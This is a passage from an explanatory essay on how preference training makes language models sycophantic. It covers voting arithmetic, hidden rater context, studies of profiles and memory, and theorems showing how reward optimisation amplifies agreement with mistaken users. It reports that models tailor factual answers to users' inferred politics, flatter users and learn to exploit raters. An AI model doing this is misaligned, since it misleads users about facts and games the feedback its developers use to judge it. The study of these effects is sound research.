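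Titova also finds that polarization can help the challenger. If the right-leaning group's ideal moves to 0.5, the challenger's chance of winning rises to about 34%, because those voters are less happy with the current policy and easier to persuade. If all the voters could see all the messages, they would have the same beliefs about the policy, and the two groups could no longer both prefer it.

### A hundred and one approvals

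In the earlier example of Condorcet's theorem, 101 raters who were each right 60% of the time reached a correct majority verdict about 98% of the time. Suppose a model tells each rater whatever they already believe. All 101 approve. About 61 get a true answer, because their belief was true, and about 40 get a false one.

Unanimous approval of tailored answers is no evidence about whether a proposition is true. When the raters all vote on one proposition, each vote in favour multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, because people are that much more likely to support it if it is true. But a rater is equally likely to approve a tailored answer whether the proposition is true or false, so any number of approvals leaves the odds unchanged. The raters are no longer voting on the same proposition, since some have approved "yes" and others "no", and the data record both as good answers.

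The truthful answer scores lower on average than tailored ones. With the numbers from the table, it scores 0.9 with the 60% of raters who are right and 0.5 with the rest, for an average of 0.74. A tailoring model gives the first group the same true answer and the rest an agreeable false one that scores 0.8, for an average of 0.86. A developer who compares averages would choose the tailoring model.

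*When is a crowd wise?* (2014) defines a crowd as wise if its combined judgement has less expected error than a randomly chosen member's. Tailored answers lose all of that benefit because each person gets back their own judgement, which is only as accurate as it was before they asked.

### Harmless and harmful tailoring

The advantage of tailoring does not depend on agreement bias in particular. Let $s_i(y)$ be the score that rater $i$ gives to answer $y$. For any $n$ raters,

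$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_y s_i(y) \;\ge\; \max_y \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(y)$$

The left side gives each rater their favourite answer, and the right side gives everyone the answer with the best average. No answer can score higher with a rater than that rater's favourite, so the left side can't be smaller. The two are equal only if one answer is everybody's favourite.

An obvious objection is that this describes good service just as well as flattery. A beginner and an engineer want different explanations of how a battery works, and both benefit from getting them. Gârbacea (2026) uses such differences to argue for personalization in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, training on the average produces a model that is direct with everyone. She cites gains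 of 15% to 30% for personalized models on LaMP, a set of tests for text tailored to a particular user.

The objection is correct, and the inequality alone doesn't show whether tailoring is harmful. That depends on where the extra score comes from. A simpler explanation is better for the beginner, so it raises $q$. An answer that adopts the reader's opinion about the minimum wage raises $a$ and may lower $q$. Whether a rise eliminates jobs in a particular town doesn't depend on who is asking, so if two readers get contradictory answers, at least one of them has been misled.

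Gârbacea similarly would let models adapt style, tone, length and technical level, but would keep factual accuracy the same for everyone. *Pander Score* (2026) offers a more precise test, under which a model panders if its support for a factual claim follows the user's apparent stance beyond what any new evidence from the user justifies. The answer should change if someone produces the town's employment records, but not if they only sound sure of themselves.

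Agreeing with a user is often correct, since many users are right. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded answers, they counted a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate kind of mistake. They also separated factual claims from religious and value-based ones, because evidence can't settle those in the same way. A tailored answer on such questions may not be false, and its harm is harder to identify. Gârbacea puts value-laden topics in a middle category, where personalization needs safeguards because it could reinforce harmful patterns. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) recommends that in political discussions a model recognise the user's view and also introduce others where appropriate.

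The harm depends partly on whether people expect to be flattered. In the formal model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an AI system receives a noisy signal of the truth and shifts its message towards each user's leaning. Users who correctly estimate the size of that shift subtract it, and people on opposite sides then move closer together because they are responding to the same signal. People who underestimate the shift converge less. If they underestimate it by more than half the original gap between them, the formula implies that the advice drives them further apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also cites an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann in which AI advice brought people's choices closer together on average, even though it was measurably sycophantic. Sycophantic advice can therefore still carry useful information, but less than the same model could have given, and people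 who don't suspect flattery lose the most.

Preference data can't show whether an answer scored highly because it suited the rater's needs or because it agreed with the rater's beliefs. A vegetarian who gets a vegetarian recipe and a partisan who gets a partisan argument both record that they preferred the answer tailored to them. According to *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026), personalized systems should distinguish adapting to a user's preferences from endorsing the user's claims, and should not treat positive feedback as evidence that a claim is correct. Standard reward modelling has no built-in way to follow that advice, because it learns only from positive feedback.

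### Raters who want different amounts of agreement

The assumption that everyone has the same $b$ is false. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a small majority chose the affirming chatbot and the others chose one that was neutral or challenging. If raters' weights differ, agreeing with each rater raises the average score by the average weight. Suppose 60% of the pool has a $b$ of 0.2, another 20% does not care about agreement, and the last 20% likes being challenged and has a $b$ of −0.2. The average weight is then 0.08. With the qualities from the table, answers that agree with each rater average 0.68, and the balanced answer scores higher, at 0.7.

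Raters who like being challenged add a kind of diversity that does protect against tailoring. They don't follow the rule "prefer what matches my view", which raters who only differ in their views still share. Enough of them would bring the average weight given to agreement below the loss in quality.

The protection lasts only while the model can't tell what each rater wants. If it can, it may agree with the 60%, stay balanced with the 20% who don't care and argue with the 20% who enjoy being challenged. The average is then 0.78. That last group will hear the opposite of whatever they believe, even when they are right. To do this, the model must infer a person's taste for argument as well as their opinion, and the opinion is often easier to spot in a single message.

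Some raters may favor answers that agree with them even if they don't value agreement, because they check surprising answers more closely than expected ones. Suppose two otherwise equal answers each have a flaw that lowers the score by 0.1 points when a rater notices it. If the rater notices it 80% of the time in the surprising answer and 20% of the time in the expected one, the surprising answer loses 0.08 points on average and the expected one loses 0.02. The expected answer therefore scores 0.06 points higher on average, even though the rater applies the same penalty whenever they notice the flaw.

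Cheng and Reshidi studied this sort of uneven checking in a model where agreement earns no direct reward. A company wants its AI system to look as reliable on a user's topic as it is on the topics it advertises. If the user checks every answer equally often, the company's best policy is to exaggerate, because a well-informed source would give bolder answers. If the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often, the best policy is to shift at least some answers towards what the user already believes. Truthful reporting isn't the best policy in either case. The model concerns a company's reputation with users, so it doesn't establish how paid raters behave, but raters who checked surprising answers more often would introduce agreement bias into their ratings.

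### The worker who learns what the boss thinks

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) addresses a version of this problem in economics. It explains why workers conform to their supervisors' opinions when pay depends on the supervisor's personal judgement, even if the supervisor is not vain.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the model. A boss needs to know some number, such as the best value for a design setting. A worker can investigate, and more effort gives a more accurate estimate. The boss has only a rougher estimate and will never learn the true number, so the boss has little choice but to reward effort by paying the worker according to how close the worker's report comes to the boss's own estimate.

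That scheme works as long as the worker doesn't know what the boss thinks. Suppose pay falls with the square of the gap between the worker's report and the boss's estimate. The worker then does best to report their best guess of the boss's estimate. If they have only their own investigation to go on, that is also their best guess of the true number, because the boss's estimate is the true number plus an error they can't predict. A worker who finds out the boss's estimate does best to repeat it, and one who has only a hint of it does best to report something between the hint and their own finding.

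The model extends to several bosses. Suppose the worker's evidence points to 10, one boss thinks the number is 6 and another thinks it is 14. If the worker must send both the same report, the best choice is 10, because moving the report towards one boss's number loses more with the other boss than it gains with the first. The bosses' errors cancel, so an honest report is best even if the worker knows both opinions. If the worker can write to each boss separately, the best reports are 6 and 14, and hiring more bosses with a wider range of opinions would not change that.

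Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest, even though they will then have less reason to work hard. Christian Ewerhart and Patrick Schmitz (2000) showed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that this sacrifice is avoidable, because with optimally designed contracts the worker will both make the effort and report truthfully. The incentive to conform comes from a particular way of judging reports, and judging them differently can remove it.

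Overcoming Bias raises another difficulty. On this account, bosses should hide their opinions until the report arrives, yet real bosses who surround themselves with yes men usually make theirs very clear. The post suggests that they may want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. People have simpler reasons to reveal their opinions to a chatbot. They are asking about something that matters to them and often state their view while explaining the question.

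### What a reward model learns when it can't see the rater

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is one example, since the data usually omit it. The rater's opinion is another whenever the prompt gives no sign of it.

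A chatbot that advises students on applying to college illustrates the problem. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most students but a serious loss for those who need the money. If the reward model had each student's income as an input, it could learn that information about the grant is valuable only to some students. Without that input, it has to give the information one score for everyone.

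*PEBS* (2026) describes the result as a fit to the average rater, who may not correspond to any actual person. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, with enough data, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that raters prefer an answer to the alternatives. A choice records which answer someone liked more, but little about how much more.

This makes the protection from a diverse pool weaker than the table suggests. Suppose raters always choose the answer they score higher, and they compare the balanced answer, one that favours a higher minimum wage, and one that opposes it. In an evenly split pool, each answer wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, so all three tie even though the balanced answer has the highest average score. If supporters make up 60% of the pool, the answer that favours a rise wins 60% of its comparisons and comes first,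 even though its average score is 0.64 and the balanced answer's is 0.7. An opponent's strong dislike of the winning answer counts no more than a supporter's mild preference for it.

Real raters are less consistent. They sometimes choose the answer they like slightly less, and how often they do so reveals how close the two answers are. If raters followed the Bradley–Terry rule with the scores in the table, the balanced answer would narrowly beat the one that favours a rise, even if 60% of them supported the rise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the average scores under certain conditions, chiefly that hidden differences between raters affect every answer independently and to the same extent. Agreement bias violates these conditions, because a rater's opinion strongly affects the score of a slanted answer and has no effect on the score of a balanced one.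 Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average scores from choices alone.

They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, which makes disagreement among raters visible. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some comparisons concerned helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in predicted scores when the model learned from the helpfulness data alone, and 77% with the harmlessness data alone. With the two combined, the figure fell to 53%, which correctly indicated that something hidden was affecting the choices. A developer could similarly take a wide range of scores as a warning that an answer pleases one political camp and annoys the other. Successful tailoring would produce no such warning, because all the raters like the answers they get.

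As long as raters' opinions stay hidden, the reward model can't learn to favour tailored answers. It gives an argument for a higher minimum wage the same score whoever reads it. This changes when the prompt reveals the rater's opinion. Supporters then rate most of the responses to prompts that sound supportive, and opponents rate most of the responses to prompts that sound opposed. Even if the pool is evenly split, the raters for each kind of prompt mostly agree with one another. Shapira and colleagues make the same point by describing the bias as a preference for the stance in the prompt, which can reward agreement with both sides of an issue if the dataset covers both.

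The hint does not have to be perfect. If a model guesses the rater's view correctly with probability $h$, its tailored answers score on average

$$q - c + b(2h-1)$$

Tailored answers beat a balanced answer when $b(2h-1) > c$. With the numbers in the table, more than 75% of the guesses must be right. The same share of the pool had to hold one view before one-sided flattery beat a balanced answer, because flattering the majority amounts to guessing that every rater belongs to it. In an evenly split pool that guess is right only half the time, so the model can do better only by using what the person writes.

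## How a model learns what a rater believes

A model needs some clue to what raters think before it can give them answers they already agree with. Annotators who judge other people's conversations provide almost no clues, so a diverse pool of them largely works as intended. But raters who write their own prompts provide many, because they may state an opinion or the model may infer one from a political label, a stored profile or weeks of earlier conversation. Most models respond to such clues, though the effect depends on the kind of question.

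### Raters the model never meets

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out the strongest limit on tailoring. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on average across all annotators, not ones that exploit that person's particular weaknesses. In their own experiments, they train models on feedback from users, where this limit doesn't apply.

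If someone asks why politicians keep pretending that a higher minimum wage helps anybody, their opinion is obvious, but a separate annotator who rates the answer could hold either view. If the annotators are evenly divided, the model can guess the rater's view no better than chance, so it gains nothing by tailoring its answer.

Even a prompt written by someone other than the rater can carry a little information about the rater. A prompt in Italian almost certainly goes to someone who reads Italian, and a developer may send medical questions to doctors. The model could then learn to satisfy the typical reader of Italian or the typical doctor, but this would reveal little about what a particular rater thinks about the minimum wage.

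The limit weakens when annotators talk to the model themselves, because their messages reveal information about them that the model can use. Williams and colleagues also note this exception.

Users who vote on their own conversations, as Chatbot Arena's voters do, probably reveal the most about what they believe, because they are asking for their own purposes and the opinions in their messages are usually real. Developers have good reasons to want these votes, which are free, allow continuous training and reflect what customers enjoy.

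The case is less clear for the paid crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF, who may have feigned some of their opinions. The model can match only the feigned opinion, but that may be enough to win the worker's vote if the worker rates in character. Williams and colleagues treat the workers as people who chatted with the model themselves, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues say the workers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the requests. In both accounts, the opinion in the prompt and the standard for judging the answer come from the same real or imagined person.

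When raters judge somebody else's conversation, the model can match the prompt writer's view but has no way to infer the rater's. In the Community Alignment conversations that the researchers opened, the model has no information about the rater when it gives its first answer, but it can learn more from each message the rater then writes. If the conversation continues from the answer the rater picked, the model can also learn from that choice.

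### Does it matter who writes the prompt?

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic reward models and language models when people rate answers to their own prompts. Raters who hold a misconception tend to favour answers that repeat it. People who write prompts share any misconception they sincerely express in them, but a separate rater may not.

Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much this could matter. As before, let $b$ be the bonus that raters give to answers that endorse their view. If authors rate their own prompts, siding with the author always earns $b$. Now suppose that the developer picks the author and the rater separately from a pool in which a share $p$ holds one view and everyone else holds the opposite view. Siding with an author who holds the first view earns $b(2p-1)$ on average, and siding with one who holds the other view earns the negative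 of that. Averaged over all authors, the bonus is

$$p \cdot b(2p-1) - (1-p) \cdot b(2p-1) = b(2p-1)^2$$

When a randomly chosen rater scores the response, siding with the prompt's author adds nothing to the expected reward if the pool is evenly split. If 70% of the pool shares a view, it adds $0.16b$, about a sixth of the $b$ it adds when authors rate their own prompts.

That average combines a gain of $0.4b$ for siding with an author from the 70% and a loss of $0.4b$ for siding with one from the 30%. The reward model would therefore learn to agree with people who hold the common view and to contradict the rest. If the common view is wrong, the people who hold it would still tend to hear that they are right. Separate raters thus only partly protect against mistakes that most people make.

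Shapira and colleagues also consider that raters, whatever their own beliefs, may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because it seems more supportive or spares the user embarrassment. A model could learn to satisfy this preference without any information about individual raters, because agreeing with the user would earn higher ratings on average. Having strangers rate the answers instead of the people who wrote the prompts wouldn't remove the preference.

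The evidence on how strongly strangers take a writer's side is mixed. Participants in the Reddit experiment by Cheng and colleagues sided with the writer, but the crowdworkers whom Sharma and colleagues tested on common misconceptions usually preferred the correction. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because Cheng's participants were asked to answer from the writer's point of view.

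Shapira and colleagues do not test their conjecture. Their experiments use existing reward models to score prepared answers and do not compare models trained on the two kinds of ratings. It is unclear whether anyone else has tested the conjecture directly. The smaller preference gap in Community Alignment is consistent with it, but that dataset also differs from the other two in several other ways.

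To test this directly, researchers could have each prompt's author and a stranger rate the same pairs of answers, then train one reward model on the authors' ratings and another on the strangers'. A third set of ratings, from strangers told to imagine being the author, would help separate the effect of sharing the author's belief from the effect of taking the author's side.

### Stated opinions and political labels

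When a user states an opinion outright, a model does not have to infer it. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues used tests written by language models and found early evidence that models tended to side with the views users expressed, and that larger models did so more. They suspected that flaws in human preferences caused this, and Sharma and colleagues later examined that hypothesis in real preference data.

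Users often reveal something about themselves without giving an opinion on the question. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of clue, identity and opinion, in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They prepared 450 policy dilemmas, each with a short news item that contained evidence for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning position. In one item, stricter air-quality standards raise investment in new renewable energy projects by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%.

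Thirteen models commented on the news items. In the baseline condition, the models saw only the news. In the others, they also saw a first-person opinion, a description of the user as a member of one of the Pew Research Center's nine American political groups, or both. Three AI judges rated each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

All 13 models shifted towards the politics they inferred from the label, even though the user had expressed no opinion on the subject. Fu and colleagues measured each model's sensitivity as the gap between its shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning users. For labels, the gap was 15.8 points for Kimi-K2.5 and 14.4 for GLM-4.7, but only 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B and 4.0 for Mistral Small 3.2.

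For stated opinions, the order was almost reversed. Llama's gap was 10.3 points and Mistral's was 8.3, while Kimi's was −5.2, meaning it moved away from the user's opinion. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of sensitivity was −0.76, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. Thirteen models are too few to settle the exact order, but a sycophancy test that used only stated opinions would clearly miss much of what Kimi does.

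Models that saw both clues usually moved about as far as they did with the stronger clue alone. When the clues conflicted, some models followed the label. For example, when a user from the group called Committed Conservatives argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi's comments moved 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B's moved 6.8. Real raters would probably mark down comments that fit the stereotype but contradict what they said, so training on raters' choices should discourage a model from relying on a label over the rater's own words.

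A label can be useful to a model even if it is wrong about many individuals. Suppose 80% of a group opposes a higher minimum wage. A model that assumes every member opposes it will be right 80% of the time. That is enough for tailoring to beat a balanced answer, which in the earlier example required more than 75% of guesses to be right. If only 70% of the group opposed a higher minimum wage, the balanced answer would do better.

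The slant was also harder to see when it came from a label. The judges found that 18% of comments in the baseline condition treated one position as the only defensible one, compared with 38% with a stated opinion and 30% with a label. Comments left out one side's facts 9% of the time at baseline, 28% with an opinion, and 20% with a label. Users who haven't expressed an opinion also have less reason to suspect that the model has adapted its answer to them.

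These labels were unusually informative because each came with a summary of the group's demographics and politics. The models had to infer what a certain kind of conservative would think about air quality, but not that the user was a conservative. AI also wrote the dilemmas and the opinions. In a check on 100 comments, the AI judges' scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.63). The experiment is good evidence that models can turn general politics into specific positions, but weaker evidence about how they would react to hints in ordinary conversation.

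### Profiles, memories and past conversations

Chat products can carry information from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT lets users write standing instructions about themselves and can save details from their chats to memory. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used these features to tell ChatGPT about a user with either typically Republican or typically Democratic views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. They then asked it eight questions on other subjects.

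The answers to the Republican persona referred more to the economy and local matters, while those to the Democratic persona referred more to democracy and global matters. Memory and standing instructions had similar effects. Repeating an opinion up to ten times did not get it saved to memory, but discussing the reasons for it usually did. This small qualitative study of three accounts suggests that a few opinions can be enough for a model to guess at others.

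Because real users don't usually list their views on four partisan issues, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* used two weeks of real chats from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. Two models tried to describe each student's politics from the chats. Claude Sonnet 4's description was reasonably accurate according to 45% of the students, and GPT 4.1 Mini's according to 71%.

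The same two models explained government policies on ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's chats. Adding the chats brought the explanations closer to the student's views only if the model had inferred those views accurately. Compared with no understanding of the student's politics, a very accurate one raised the match by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

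Personal advice showed a different pattern. The researchers adapted ten Reddit disputes in which the community had found the writer at fault, and counted how often a model failed to suggest that the writer was at fault in any way. A memory profile distilled from the student's chats raised that share by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The full chats had smaller effects on these models, from 2 to 12 points. Neither the profile nor the full chats had a significant effect on GPT 5.1.

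How well the model understood the student's personality made no clear difference to the advice. Some models even became more agreeable after long conversations that had nothing to do with the student, by as much as 15 points for Llama 4 Scout. This is probably because the question already reveals what the person wants to hear. Almost everyone who asks whether they were wrong hopes the answer is no, whatever their politics or personality. A model could learn to give that answer even without information about its annotators, as long as they judge the answer from the asker's point of view.

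Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a profile has to fit the user. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed for a particular persona, in which invented users made doubtful claims. Fourteen models answered the messages alone and with various kinds of extra material. The table gives the average change from the message-alone answers in the share that inappropriately agreed with the user.

| Material before the user's message | Change (percentage points) |
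|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with the same or another user, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A profile of a different user | Little change |
| A long conversation about mathematics, science and coding, without a profile | −1.45 |

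The user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile changed little, so the presence of personal details alone can't explain the increase.

The user's message stated the claim, so the models could tell what the user believed without the profile. A profile that fit the claim may have made it seem more sincere or more important to the user. If so, a profile is useful to a model even when the prompt states the user's opinion.

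How open a message sounded to disagreement also mattered. With no extra material, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of the messages that sounded closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those that sounded open. A single message can therefore give a model clues about a person's openness to disagreement as well as their opinion.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that profiles and retrieved memories made models more sycophantic. Across 13 models, its measure of sycophantic bias worsened by 61.7% on average. The researchers designed the memories to be related to each question but not to help answer it, so the models had no good reason to change their answers.

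Stored profiles matter most when developers train a model on its users' own votes, because the model may then have the profile of the person rating it. None of these studies trained a model on such votes. They show that models respond to personal information once training is finished. A model that also does this during training gives raters tailored answers, which they can then reward.

### Why personal details often leave factual answers unchanged

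*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026), a study of factual questions, seems to suggest the opposite. It tested nine models on 499 philosophy questions and 500 law questions, each with up to ten possible answers. The user claimed to believe strongly in one of the wrong answers. Half of the tests began with a description of the user's age, education, work and personality.

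On the philosophy questions, eight of the nine models agreed with the wrong answer about as often whether or not they had the description. The same was true of seven of the nine on the law questions, where Mistral Small 3.2 agreed less often when it had the description (57.2%) than when it didn't (67.8%). Most of the loss in accuracy came from the user's stated belief, which lowered accuracy on the philosophy questions by an average of 14 percentage points without a description and 15 points with one.

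This result conflicts less with the others than it seems, because the descriptions contained no information about what the user believed. Kelley and Riedl picked both the description and the wrong answer at random. Knowing that someone is a retired extravert with a degree doesn't help a model guess which mistake they will make about criminal procedure. The descriptions closely resembled the mismatched profiles that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used, which also had little effect.

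The user had also already stated a firm belief in both versions of the test, so a description could add little. Fu and colleagues similarly found that a second clue moved models little further than the stronger clue alone. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not side with the user by choosing favourable facts or leaving out an objection, as they could when commenting on the news.

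The study shows that irrelevant personal details don't usually make models endorse more factual mistakes, but it leaves open whether relevant ones would. A better test would give the model a user profile that makes a particular mistaken belief likely, such as a history of reading about the dangers of vaccines, followed by a factual question that doesn't state the user's belief.

The same kind of description did have effects when answers could be longer. In debates, an AI judge rated the reply written with the description as more open to the user's position in 70.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. For one model, Qwen3 235B, a sentence or two of demographic details produced this effect, but a paragraph about the history of Washington, DC, did not. The judge looked for hedging and less confident wording, however, so much of the change may have been in how the replies were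 phrased. Over ten rounds of argument, the description alone did not make Qwen3 give up its position more often, but it did so more often when the opponent's arguments also drew on invented personal experiences.

When users asked for general advice, the descriptions made the models more willing to challenge them. The reply written with the description was more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8% of comparisons. Models often used the person's traits to suggest a different way of seeing the situation. When Kelley and Riedl used Reddit disputes, the descriptions didn't change how much blame the models assigned to the writer, whereas the students' memory profiles had made three of the five models much more forgiving. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, while Kelley and Riedl let the models decide how to use the description. Some of the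 extra agreement may therefore come from the instruction rather than from what the model knew about the person.

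## How training turns the preference into tailored answers

A bias in the ratings affects users only if training carries it into the language model's answers. Shapira and colleagues worked out the condition under which this happens, and it can hold even if the ratings come equally from both sides of an issue.

### How training reweights a model's answers

Shapira and colleagues mark each answer with an indicator, $A(x,y)$, which is 1 if answer $y$ endorses the view that prompt $x$ conveys and 0 if it doesn't. The indicator doesn't depend on whether the view is true, so it measures sycophancy only on prompts that convey a false view.

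The standard RLHF goal, which rewards high scores and penalizes drift from the starting model, has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows exponentially with its score, and $Z$ rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose that before this stage a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and that every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one. With $\beta = 1$, agreeing answers get about 2.72 times the weight of correcting ones, so their share rises to 40%. With $\beta = 2$ it rises to 65%, and with $\beta = 3$ to 83%. The reward model is the same in all three cases, and only $\beta$, which sets the pressure to score well, changes.

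In general, the change in agreement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(A,\; e^{\beta r}\right)$$

where the covariance is over the answers that the model would have given before training. Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing answers carry more weight than average. Because $A$ is either 0 or 1, the right side can also be written as

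$$\frac{1}{Z}\,p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers that agreed before training, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. The factor $p(1-p)$ is tiny when the model rarely endorsed the mistake before training. In the example, a model that started at 1% agreement would reach only about 7% with $\beta = 2$, so knowing a subject well gives some protection even against a biased reward model.

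When the pressure is weak, the weight $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

Under strong pressure, a few exceptional answers can affect the result more than the average score does. Suppose all correcting answers score 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 5. Agreeing answers then average only 0.5, and weak pressure ($\beta = 0.1$) reduces agreement slightly, from 20% to 19.4%. With $\beta = 1$, the charming answers get so much weight that agreement rises to 59%, although a developer who looked only at average scores would have expected it to fall.

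### From comparisons to a rule about agreement

The difference in scores has to come from the raters' choices. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can teach the reward model which kind is better. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the probability $P$ that raters prefer the agreeing answer, convert it to log-odds, and average over the pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing beats correcting})}{1 - P(\text{agreeing beats correcting})}\right]$$

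Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to another equal the difference in the answers' scores. If the rule describes the raters accurately, a positive $B$ means that agreeing answers score higher on average, so weak training will increase agreement.

A bias that is barely visible in the ratings can dominate a model's answers if training amplifies it enough. In HH-RLHF, when exactly one of two answers agreed inappropriately, raters preferred that answer about 58% of the time. As an illustration, if every such comparison had those odds, $B$ would be about 0.32, and a model that started at 20% agreement would move to 26% with $\beta = 1$, 56% with $\beta = 5$ and 86% with $\beta = 10$.

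Agreeing answers can win most comparisons while $B$ is still negative, because log-odds give heavy weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose agreeing answers beat nine in ten corrections 60% of the time, but beat the tenth, an exceptionally clear one, only 1% of the time. They win 54% of comparisons overall, yet $B$ is about −0.09. Excellent corrections can therefore protect a reward model even if they are rare, as long as raters strongly prefer them.

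Real raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a version that allows for error. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted reward model is off by one percentage point on average, agreeing answers are sure to score higher on average once $B$ exceeds about 0.11, which corresponds to winning about 53% of the time.

Because $B$ is defined for one prompt at a time, it can be positive for prompts on opposite sides of the same issue, as Shapira and colleagues stress. Opposing preferences therefore need not cancel out. Suppose supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage each write half of the prompts and rate the answers to their own, and each group prefers the answer on its side 60% of the time. If we ignore the prompts and pool the comparisons, the argument for a rise wins exactly half of them, and the data look balanced.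 Yet $B$ is about 0.41 for both kinds of prompt. The reward model takes both the prompt and the answer as input, so it can learn from both halves of the data to favor agreement.

Covering more issues may not help either. If the data also included supporters and opponents of gun control, nuclear power and rent caps, the winning answers would all agree with their prompts, even though they would share no political direction. A reward model that learned to favor agreement with the prompt would fit all of the data, and it might then apply that rule to subjects no rater had seen. Shapira and colleagues don't test whether the rule extends to new subjects, but a model trained on varied examples is likely to find this kind of shortcut.

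The theorems assume an ideal case with unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Actual training meets none of these conditions. Language models also learn to give answers that exploit a reward model's errors, which could change the size of the effect or reverse it.

### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers, from collections such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, and added pressure from a mistaken user. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure. In others, the user disputed the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The reward tilt is the average score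 of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones.

The tilt was positive on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Disputing the model's answer produced a positive tilt slightly more often than suggesting a wrong one, and the rates were similar across question sets and reward models. On the remaining prompts, the reward models generally favoured the correction, so they hadn't learned to always favour agreement.

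A positive tilt can have causes other than agreement bias. A reward model that lacks the relevant fact might score the wrong answer higher regardless of who suggested it. The percentage alone can't distinguish this from a learned preference for agreement.

The tilt predicted what happened when Shapira and colleagues optimized against the reward model. They used best-of-$N$ selection, in which a language model writes $N$ answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. A larger $N$ has much the same effect as a larger $\beta$. In the extreme case, where a fifth of the answers agree with the user and agreeing answers always score higher than the others, the selected answer agrees 59% of the time with four answers and 97% of the time with sixteen.

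As $N$ grew, the winning answers agreed with the mistaken user more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative tilt. Shapira and colleagues had measured the tilt on a different model's answers, so the prediction carried over from one model's answers to another's. The model also agreed with mistaken users more often after RLHF than before it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a similar process with an AI judge in place of human raters. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed these values. After 1,000 training steps, the emphasizing rubrics led to inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than the suppressing ones. Values picked at random moved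 the rate in both directions. The 2.95-point difference is modest for values chosen to produce it, which suggests that a judge's preference for warmth doesn't automatically make a model sycophantic.

### Training on users' own thumbs

Williams and colleagues show most clearly that a model can learn to treat people differently. They trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, each of whom judged the replies to their own messages.

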